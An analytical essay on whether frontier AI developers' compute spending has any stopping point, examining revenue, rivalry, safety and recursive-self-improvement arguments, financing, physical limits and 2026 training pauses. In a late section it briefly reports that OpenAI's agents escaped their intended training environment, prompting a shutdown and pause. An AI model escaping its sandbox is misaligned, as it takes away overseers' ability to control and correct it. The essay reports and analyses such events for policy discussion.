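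Suppose that another $100 billion of compute would raise a developer's chance of being the first to build AGI by one percentage point. The purchase would be worth $50 billion, half its cost, if the company would collect $5 trillion from AGI, and $200 billion, twice its cost, if it would collect $20 trillion. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so anyone can justify a purchase by assuming a larger payoff. However, the payoff would have to be unlimited to justify every purchase regardless of price.

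The value of AGI also depends on when it arrives. Investors who want a return of 10 per cent a year would pay about $3.8 trillion in 2026 for $5 trillion arriving in 2029, Altman's deadline for AGI. They would pay only about $0.5 trillion for the same sum arriving in 2050, the median year in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey. The earlier date makes the same AGI worth more than seven times as much in 2026, so it can justify far more compute.

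The argument is unsound as a case for unlimited spending. It could justify a particular purchase if the developer estimated how much the compute would improve its chances of building AGI, how much of AGI's value it would collect, and when. Altman's promise included none of these estimates, and Anthropic's $40 trillion figure refers to the work AI might do and doesn't specify Anthropic's share of the proceeds.

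### AI will do the research

The research argument says that compute will eventually produce its own researchers:

1. More compute produces AI that can do AI research.
2. This AI improves later models faster than human researchers could.
3. The automated researchers need compute to run on, and more compute for their experiments.
4. The developer should therefore buy compute now to build them and more later to use them.

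OpenAI's goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 rests on the first two premises. Anthropic's prospectus does too, if Mowshowitz is right that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He also commented that Anthropic "will need more" compute than it has already committed to.

A simple formula shows why success at automating research would increase the demand for chips. Suppose a laboratory's research output is the square root of the product of two numbers, its researchers and the chips available for experiments. If AI increases the number of researchers a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same, output rises only tenfold, because the researchers have to wait for chips. Each additional chip then adds ten times as much output as before. A laboratory that couldn't justify buying another chip with only human researchers might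 be able to justify buying many more.

Nobody knows the right formula for how research output depends on researchers and chips. If every researcher needed their own chips to get anything done, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would produce no more than before. If they could do good work by thinking harder about old experiments, the same increase in researchers might raise output much more than tenfold, and the laboratory would have less reason to buy chips.

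METR's review of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research, but it is less clear that the speedup will compound. If each doubling of a model's ability takes twice as much research as the last, doubling researchers' productivity will only keep progress at the same pace. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that more automation "may simply be the necessary next step to maintain the current pace".

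In a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI that helps only slightly with research could lead to AI that replaces researchers within a few years. The model's results depend mainly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks and how far it can go, both of which are very uncertain. Nobody has systematically replicated the model.

This argument doesn't assume its conclusion, because one can test whether AI speeds up research without buying the next data centre. The part about building automated researchers is plausible and has some supporting evidence. But the argument is more open-ended than the revenue argument, because disappointing results can also count as a reason to buy chips. Faster progress would make chips more valuable, but if progress doesn't speed up, the developer can say that its automated researchers had too few of them.

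### Somebody else will build it anyway

The rivalry argument doesn't require compute to be profitable:

1. If this company doesn't build AGI, another one will.
2. It would be worse if the other company got there first.
3. More compute improves this company's chance of being first, so it should buy more.

In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman argued that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Dahlgren, in *From the AI company storybook*, describes the general version of this argument as a reason to move quickly so that "none of the bad guys build it first". Dahlgren, who admits to exaggerating, adds that it can be an excuse for neglecting safety.

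The first premise is nearly true for any one company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would carry on. But the industry has helped make it true. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly to counter Google, and former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, which competes with both. The forecast is self-fulfilling because each company continues when it expects the others to, which gives them reason to expect the same of it.

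Spending announcements have the same effect. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead in the AI "race" but warned that its lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. A reader at Anthropic could take this as a reason to buy more compute, which would give Google a reason to do the same.

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game that shows how far this kind of escalation can go. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 if the rival then gives up. The rival faces the same choice, and both can end up bidding several dollars to win one.

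In the AI version, two developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion. They take turns spending enough to get $10 billion ahead, and neither can recover what it has spent.

| Developer behind has spent | Developer ahead has spent | If the developer behind stops | If it spends $20 billion more and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $50 billion | loses $40 billion | gains $40 billion |
| $90 billion | $100 billion | loses $90 billion | loses $10 billion |
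| $190 billion | $200 billion | loses $190 billion | loses $110 billion |

In every row, the developer pays $20 billion more to get $100 billion if it wins, so winning leaves it $80 billion better off than stopping. It should continue if it thinks its rival has more than a one in five chance of giving up next. Past spending does not affect this calculation, so the reasoning that justified going from $40 billion to $60 billion also justifies going from $190 billion to $210 billion, by which point the two companies have together spent about four times what the prize is worth.

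A timeline claim can make this worse. If the developers come to believe that the prize is worth $400 billion, a one in twenty chance that the rival will give up justifies spending the next $20 billion. The auctioneer collects both bids. The nearest equivalent in AI is a chipmaker like Nvidia, which sells to both sides.

Unlike Shubik's bidders, real developers can earn a lot by coming second. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic gets 55 per cent of what American businesses pay for access to language models through APIs. OpenAI and Anthropic together get 86 per cent, which leaves OpenAI with 31 per cent. A company that can earn tens of billions of dollars from second place has much less reason to spend whatever it takes to come first. The auction describes the industry well only if being first to AGI makes everyone else's products worthless,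 which some believers in recursive self-improvement expect.

If the second premise means that a company is the most responsible developer, it can be true of at most one company. Each could still reasonably prefer its own judgement to a rival's. The rivalry argument can therefore be sound for each company, given what the others are doing, even if all of them would be better off if everyone bought less compute. It is unsound as a defence of the whole industry, because the industry can't justify its own behaviour by saying it would have happened anyway.

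### Only the leaders can make it safe

Developers who worry about the dangers of AI have another reason to stay near the front:

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI in any case.
2. Only a company with the most capable models can learn how to make them safe and persuade others to follow.
3. Keeping up with the most capable models takes roughly as much compute as rivals have.
4. A company that cares about safety should therefore keep buying compute.

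Anthropic is the best-known example. Observer quotes Amodei as saying the company has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", which would be harder to show if it were far behind its competitors. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes an essay arguing that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety justifications and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". If that's right, this is motivated reasoning, though the essay's evidence is mostly an impression of how the company behaves.

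The second premise is partly true, since researchers can't test a model they can't use. But METR examined Anthropic's models and internal data without training a frontier model of its own. Some safety research requires changing how a model is trained, which is easier to do at an AI developer. Much of the rest requires access to models and a modest number of chips.

Anthropic said safety received 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. Safety's share was 12 per cent in the part of that work driven by AI. The figures cover a single week and depend on what Anthropic counted as safety. If the 6 per cent share holds for new purchases, 94 of every 100 chips the company adds for research go to other work, much of which makes its models more capable.

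The argument succeeds only if the work on those 6 chips reduces the danger by more than the work on the other 94 increases it. Anthropic could reply that a less careful company would otherwise have used the 94 chips. That is sometimes plausible, because chips are scarce, and Anthropic's deal with SpaceX did take capacity that Musk could have used to develop Grok. But the deal also gives SpaceX money that Musk can use to buy more chips.

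OpenAI once gave a safety argument that depended on chips remaining scarce. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, his February 2023 essay, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest outcome was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was that an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang", so there would be fewer chips on which a new AGI could suddenly run at enormous scale. He also suggested that the leading developers might eventually need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models.

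Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. If AGI arrives after this expansion, it will have far more chips to run on than it would have had in 2023, so this reason for wanting it soon has become much weaker.

OpenAI could argue that its chips aren't an overhang because customers are using them, and that people get used to each new model before the next one appears. But a company can move chips from customers to a new system much faster than it can build data centres. OpenAI could also say that its rivals would otherwise have bought the chips, but that relies on the rivalry argument.

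The safety argument supports having access to frontier models and enough compute to study them. It supports matching every competitor's purchases only if one assumes that competitors will buy at the same rate whatever the safety-minded company does. The argument also sets no limit on how much compute is enough, because each company that keeps up helps push the frontier further away.

### Spending as proof that AGI is near

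Compute can also serve as evidence for the forecasts that justify buying it. A developer says AGI is near and raises money for data centres. Commentators cite the data centres as proof that well-informed people expect AGI soon, which makes it easier for the developer to raise money for more.

Sarma and colleagues identify this loop in their review of AGI forecasting. The firms with the largest investments often make the boldest timeline claims, so their forecasts and spending "reinforce each other rather than serve as independent confirmation". Yet Sarma and colleagues also rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, and they say their ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is. The spending has been consistent, but the loop is a good reason to rate it lower on independence.

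The earlier example of the chief executive shows how double counting works. Hearing the executive say "soon" raised the probability of AGI within five years from 20 to about 23 per cent. Suppose an investor then learns that the company has ordered a huge data centre, and thinks such an order is twice as likely if AGI is coming within five years as it would be otherwise. Treating the order as separate evidence raises the probability to about 37 per cent. But if the company would place the same order whenever its executive expected AGI soon, the order only confirms that the executive meant it, and the probability should stay at 23 per cent.

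The largest technology companies spend the most. The RAND team's 2025 figure for AI infrastructure spending by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta was more than $300 billion a year. After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that those four companies planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

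Spending on this scale is good evidence that these companies expect strong demand for computing, but much weaker evidence that they expect AGI, because ordinary AI products could use the data centres' full capacity. Microsoft, for example, kept investing in AI while Nadella was playing down the prospect of AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that firms may also spend because they fear a rival will reach AGI first, and that the largest firms have few other attractive places to put so much money.

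Saini and Wang report that share prices around the world had fallen sharply by October 2026 as investors questioned whether the trillions going into chips and data centres would pay off quickly enough. Rising investment and falling share prices are both mostly evidence about what people expect to earn, and anyone who treats the first as evidence that AGI is near should also treat the second as evidence that it isn't.

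### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Spending is an even weaker signal when the money comes from the companies that receive it. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. If a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer reports a $10 billion investment. Investors may take these as two separate signs of demand for AI, although the same $10 billion produced both.

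The chipmaker's risk depends on whether it could have sold the chips to someone else. If it had chips left over, it acquired $10 billion in shares for $4 billion. If other customers would have paid cash, it gave up $10 billion in sales and made a more serious bet on the developer. Chips were scarce in 2026, which makes circular financing less worrying than it would be in a glut.

Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the buyers in the $26 billion private placement alongside Anthropic's share sale, and Anthropic is a large customer of some of them. Parekh reports that Anthropic has agreed to about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google-designed chips through Broadcom, and to spend about $115 billion with Google Cloud. Amazon has a similar arrangement. Askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, relays an announcement that Amazon was investing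 $5 billion and might invest up to $20 billion more, in addition to the $8 billion it had already invested.

These sums are too small to explain most of Anthropic's purchases. Its commitments to Broadcom and Google Cloud are more than ten times the entire $26 billion placement, and Amazon's investments would cover at most 30 per cent of the $110 billion or more that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue and spent about $18.8 billion on compute, so its revenue was enough to cover its compute bill without money from suppliers.

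Circular financing can still make a downturn worse. Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers failed. Google and Nvidia hold shares in Anthropic instead of loans, but if Anthropic ran into trouble, those shares would lose value just as it cut its orders. Both companies would then have a reason to invest more to keep a customer in business, whatever they thought about AGI.

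OpenAI has relied more heavily than Anthropic on suppliers for investment. Amazon and Nvidia provided 73 per cent of the investment OpenAI announced in February 2026, while suppliers and other business partners provided about 24 per cent of what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November. Anthropic's share price is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's of how investors who don't sell chips or data centres value an AI developer.

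## Whether the spending has a stopping point

A gambler who decides to leave the casino after losing £200 has set himself a stopping point. He chose it in advance and will know when he reaches it, but he can still change his mind and keep playing unless £200 is all he has and nobody will lend him more.

A stopping point is a condition under which a developer would stop adding compute. It might stop because returns fall too low, money or electricity runs out, AGI arrives, or the danger becomes too great. How much any of these conditions restrains a developer depends on whether somebody stated it beforehand, whether outsiders can observe it, and whether the developer can get around it.

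### When the next purchase isn't worth it

In the earlier example, another $100 billion of compute was worth $200 billion because it added one percentage point to a developer's chance of winning a $20 trillion prize. If it added only 0.4 points, it would be worth $80 billion, so the developer should stop. The developer would break even at 0.5 points.

Suppose each purchase adds 70 per cent as much to the developer's chances as the one before.

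| $100 billion purchase | Points added to the chance of winning | Worth if the prize is $20 trillion | Worth if the prize is $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Second | 0.70 | $140 billion | $280 billion |
| Third | 0.49 | $98 billion | $196 billion |
| Fourth | 0.34 | $69 billion | $137 billion |
| Fifth | 0.24 | $48 billion | $96 billion |

With a $20 trillion prize, the developer stops after the second purchase. Doubling the prize justifies only two more, so this rule sets a limit even for someone who expects AGI to be enormously valuable. But the third purchase falls short by only $2 billion. An executive who thought it would add 0.51 points would buy it, and nobody could show that the estimate was wrong.

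Oil companies make similar bets when they drill, but they have records of thousands of earlier wells, while the race to AGI happens only once. If a developer's chance of winning without the extra compute were about 20 per cent, distinguishing a gain of one percentage point from a gain of 0.4 with reasonable confidence would require observing roughly 36,000 races with the extra compute and another 36,000 without it. The stopping point therefore depends on a probability that the developer estimates for itself and that no outsider can audit.

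The rule also ignores harm to other people. Suppose an accident would cost the world $100 trillion, and the first purchase raised the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm would be $100 billion, which cancels the developer's entire expected profit, but a developer that counted only its own returns would still buy.

Revenue is easier to check, especially now that Anthropic is listed and has to publish its results. If each new dollar of compute brought in less than a dollar of revenue for several quarters, investors would see it. But Anthropic hasn't said what ratio would make it stop spending, and weak sales could lead it to spend more instead. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it may respond to falling sales by training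 the next model sooner.

### How much spending leads to more

Suppose each round of spending justifies g times as much in the next. At g = 0.5, an initial $100 billion leads to $50 billion, then $25 billion, and so on, and the total never exceeds $200 billion. In general, the total approaches the first round divided by (1 − g) if g is below 1, and grows without limit if g is 1 or above.

| g | Total after ten rounds | Total if the rounds never end |
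|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 0.9 | about $650 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1.0 | $1 trillion | no limit |
| 1.2 | about $2.6 trillion | no limit |

Small errors in g matter a lot when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the eventual total to $2 trillion, and nobody can measure g that precisely. g also depends partly on what investors believe. If a chief executive persuades them that AGI is two years away, they may supply more money after the same results, which raises g without any change in the technology.

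The best evidence concerns a narrower loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into three parts. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three parts. When it is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

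They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They put the first strength at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, and estimate the second at 6.5 from how scores rise with computing power. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the third must be more than about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

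Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a company survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude had added nothing at the start, their productivity rose about 9 per cent with each point, and the strength of the whole loop comes to about 0.56. An outside boost to research would then eventually produce about 2.3 times as much progress as it would without the loop, but the acceleration would fade.

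Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each of them would have made research about 19 per cent more productive, which is above the threshold.

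The first strength may also have changed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms improve, extra effort achieves less than it used to. Lowering the first strength from 1 to 0.8 would raise the threshold from 15 to about 19 per cent.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing further until the company gets more compute. If this model held, automated researchers would soon give a developer another reason to buy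 chips.

Even if the research loop is weak, the spending loop could be strong, because better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for chips. In the fuller version of the model, the revenue and investment loops add to the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the others would need to add only 0.44 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated those loops yet, but they expect them to be slower.

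*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time taken by each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Software might improve that quickly, but developers order data-centre capacity a year or more ahead. Even if the spending loop had no limit, investors would therefore have some time to look at the results between rounds.

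### Who measures AI-led research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests that the research loop is strengthening fast. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

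IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore chose the tasks, supplied the records and built the model that did the rating. It also has conflicting incentives, since a high figure impresses investors but makes stricter safety measures harder to avoid.

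Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and the effect on speed could be small. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the company's time, and Claude now did them instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude helps with most of the other work too, so the real figure could be higher.

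Anthropic decided in November that it had met its twofold threshold, but it relied partly on forecasts, so the decision doesn't establish a sustained doubling in speed. METR's outside estimate of about twofold over a year is better evidence.

Staff surveys are a weaker basis for such estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. But it also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. Anthropic could therefore overestimate how much Claude helps its engineers and still underestimate the risk.

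OpenAI published its own measurements in September, when it announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used rather than how much research it produced, and OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with them.

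A chart of how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them comes closer to measuring output. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge, the chart overstates their success rate. The writer Ramez Naam, who is sceptical that an intelligence explosion has begun, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

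OpenAI also reported that researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. AI may have caused the increase, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the same problem with Anthropic's Mythos model. Its unusually large improvement might have been the start of an acceleration, or the result of an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

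The measurements support the view that AI now does a lot of AI research, but the strength of the feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is too uncertain for developers to use it to decide when to stop spending. No developer has committed to stop buying chips if its loop proves weak or too strong.

### How long the money would last

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments run until 2045, so comparing them with its $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months makes its position look worse than it is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of the total falls before the end of 2030.

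Anthropic would find it hard to avoid much of the spending it has committed to. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion, with the largest share, $121.3 billion, going to Google. Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) describes a slightly earlier total, of which $213.8 billion, about a quarter, carried conditions or termination rights that gave Anthropic a possible way out.

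These contracts make falling demand a weaker reason to stop. A developer that must pay for chips anyway saves very little by leaving them idle, so it will keep running them even if the results are disappointing. Lack of money would mainly stop it from signing new contracts.

A rough calculation shows how far away that limit might be. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, and its non-compute costs at about $31 billion. The Tech Portal reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It raised about another $105 billion in November. After paying the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the first year, it would have about $200 billion left.

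If the rest of the payments due by the end of 2030 were spread evenly and covered all of Anthropic's compute, the money would run out in the spring of 2030. So the company could probably survive for more than three years without growth. Its investors and lenders would probably refuse to finance more before then.

Some of Anthropic's financing would become more expensive if its revenue fell short. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a UA.News article citing Fortune, describes a deal that lets Anthropic cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) to the chipmaker Broadcom. The interest rate is normally 9 per cent but rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

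Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price, receiving $1 billion of shares for every $850 million it was owed. The parties set these conditions in advance, and Anthropic can't change them alone. But missing them only makes borrowing more expensive, so Anthropic could keep buying compute.

Another arrangement gives lenders less reason to be cautious. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding. If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion, instead of the $5 billion they would lose without the guarantee.

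The fall in AI shares that autumn tested how much investors could restrain developers. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 145 per cent to less than 50 per cent, and estimates of its value had dropped by at least a quarter. Yet its disclosed commitments rose from $895.4 billion on 2 November to $900.9 billion on 10 November, a period in which technology shares fell sharply. Contracts this large take months to negotiate, so an increase over one week does not show that Anthropic ignored the market. A week later, it sold its shares at a price above the planned range.

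OpenAI is closer to a financial limit. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and a year later it was struggling to raise $20 billion. Its draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders can't compare its cash with its payments year by year. A lack of funding can stop either company, because they can't force anyone to invest. But neither has named a share price, loss or level of debt at which it would stop, and a persuasive forecast of AGI could keep investors funding them for longer.

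### Power, chips and memory

Developers' spending faces physical limits that persuasion can't change, such as the supply of electricity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists permit delays, legal challenges and shortages of chips and data-centre equipment among the company's risks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a shortage of it can delay a data centre that already has its power and processors.

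Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. If that growth continued for five years, AI would need about 73 times as much electricity, even if chips did 40 per cent more work per watt each year. Companies would probably have trouble building enough power stations and grid connections long before then.

If the four largest technology companies' capital spending kept rising by 77 per cent a year, the increase they planned for 2026, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of annual US GDP. Cunningham and colleagues mention that investment in AI could "run out of GDP". Spending growth will almost certainly have to slow, but companies could still add a great deal of compute every year.

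The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic thought energy and chip shortages were unlikely to stall progress, because it saw no sign of the trend flattening. Its October prospectus was more cautious, as prospectuses usually are. A smooth trend is also weak evidence about limits that companies haven't reached yet.

Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations over the previous three years totalled $85 billion, about 12 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Some of the cancelled projects probably moved elsewhere.

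Developers can also work around a shortage for a while by spending more. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, although Reuters couldn't verify the report. Anthropic has also begun leasing equipment and arranging for other companies to provide the buildings and power. When chips are scarce, a developer may pay more for each one or sign contracts further ahead. A physical limit can therefore restrict how much compute developers get while increasing how much they spend on it.

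Shortages of power, chips and memory are outside a developer's control, and outsiders can observe many of the delays they cause. But unlike a promise to stop, shortages set no fixed point at which spending stops. They also end once somebody builds more factories and power stations, so they may only postpone purchases.

### After leaders said AGI had arrived

If developers buy compute to build AGI, they might stop once it arrives. In early September 2026, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders began speaking of AGI's arrival. But Axios also reported that Astra was heralded as a "generational leap" towards AGI, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't quite reached it.

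There is no public sign that OpenAI planned to buy less compute as a result. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was already working on its next goal, an automated AI researcher that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI did scale back its fundraising later that year, but it did so because of the market.

Anthropic added to its plans around the end of September, when it began signing contracts for its own leased data-centre capacity, including a five-year lease with payments of $125.2 billion. Anthropic hadn't claimed to have reached AGI, so these contracts don't test whether a developer stops spending when it gets there. They do show that its rivals' claims gave it no reason to stop competing.

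A company that had AGI might sensibly buy more chips. Suppose an hour of computing costs $3, and the best model can do work in that hour that customers will pay $5 for. If a new model can do $40 worth of work in the same hour, the developer will want as many chips as it can get until competition lowers the price of that work. Only the spending meant to invent AGI would become unnecessary.

This reasoning is sound, but it changes what investors should expect for their money. Before AGI, a developer could justify large losses as the cost of reaching it, but afterward it should be able to show that the promised returns have begun. OpenAI's large quarterly losses don't disprove its claim, since customers need time to put a new model to use, but if the losses continue for years, it will be harder to argue that AGI repays any amount spent on it.

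Developers can also replace the goal. When OpenAI reported its progress towards recursive self-improvement in September, Willison (2026) remarked, "I think it's their new AGI". That may be unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its research goals a year earlier. But the new goal is also a weak stopping point, because a system that improves itself could always use more compute for the next improvement. OpenAI hasn't said that it would stop buying compute if it reached its March 2028 target.

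### Safety rules and the 2026 pauses

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI stated this condition long in advance and included a probability. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and likely to succeed, and it has a strong interest in deciding that none is. Altman has said he doesn't know whether Anthropic's approach is safe, so he couldn't say whether Anthropic met the charter's first requirement. If OpenAI helped a rival, it might also hand over its chips, and the industry would then use as much compute as before.

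Anthropic's original promise applied more directly to its own work. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic wrote the thresholds and ran most of the tests itself, so it kept a good deal of control. Still, it had told the public in advance what kind of evidence would make it stop, and breaking the promise would have been embarrassing.

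Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it won't necessarily pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If three developers were each about a month apart, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause under such a rule, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic has a reasonable argument that pausing alone might only let a less careful company take the lead. But the rule now restrains Anthropic least when the race is closest, which is also when it has the most reason to cut corners.

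In a June article, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for developers everywhere to slow down or pause together, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. His warning carries weight because slowing down would cost his employer money, but he gave no measurement that would show when "much longer" had passed.

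OpenAI paused some work that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had escaped their intended environment, it shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued. Until 6 August, most of the chips assigned to the remaining experiments on Astra-class models were for testing safety and security improvements.

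On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities and restricted where researchers could run it. OpenAI reports that the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply the following changes for every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed.

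| Chips assigned to | Before the new restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | about 25 | about 10 |
| Other models | about 75 | about 87 |
| Total | 100 | about 98 |

The restrictions cut work on the riskiest model by more than half, as intended, but hardly reduced compute use because researchers found other things to run. Some of that other work may have been safer, or even useful for safety. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and suggested that discussions about slowing AI should cover what developers do with the chips they free up. The figures come from OpenAI and cover only reinforcement learning, but the company had little to gain from showing how small the overall reduction was.

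Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic left its chips idle or used them for something else while it delayed training its next large model. Given how short of compute it was, it probably found another use for them.

After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The announcement did not cover less capable models or orders for new data centres, and OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident enough.

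A pause in training also does not stop the delivery of compute that a developer has already reserved. When Anthropic published its prospectus, it had reserved $125 billion to $150 billion worth of capacity that it expects between 2028 and 2031, in addition to the capacity arriving in 2026 and 2027.

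## What governments, investors and outsiders can check or require

OpenAI said in September that it would resume its most advanced work once it was confident in its safeguards. Officials had no measurements of their own to check whether that confidence was justified. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies developing it. The Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves.

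A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report put its research speed-up below a factor of two, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A legislator who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was surer than it was.

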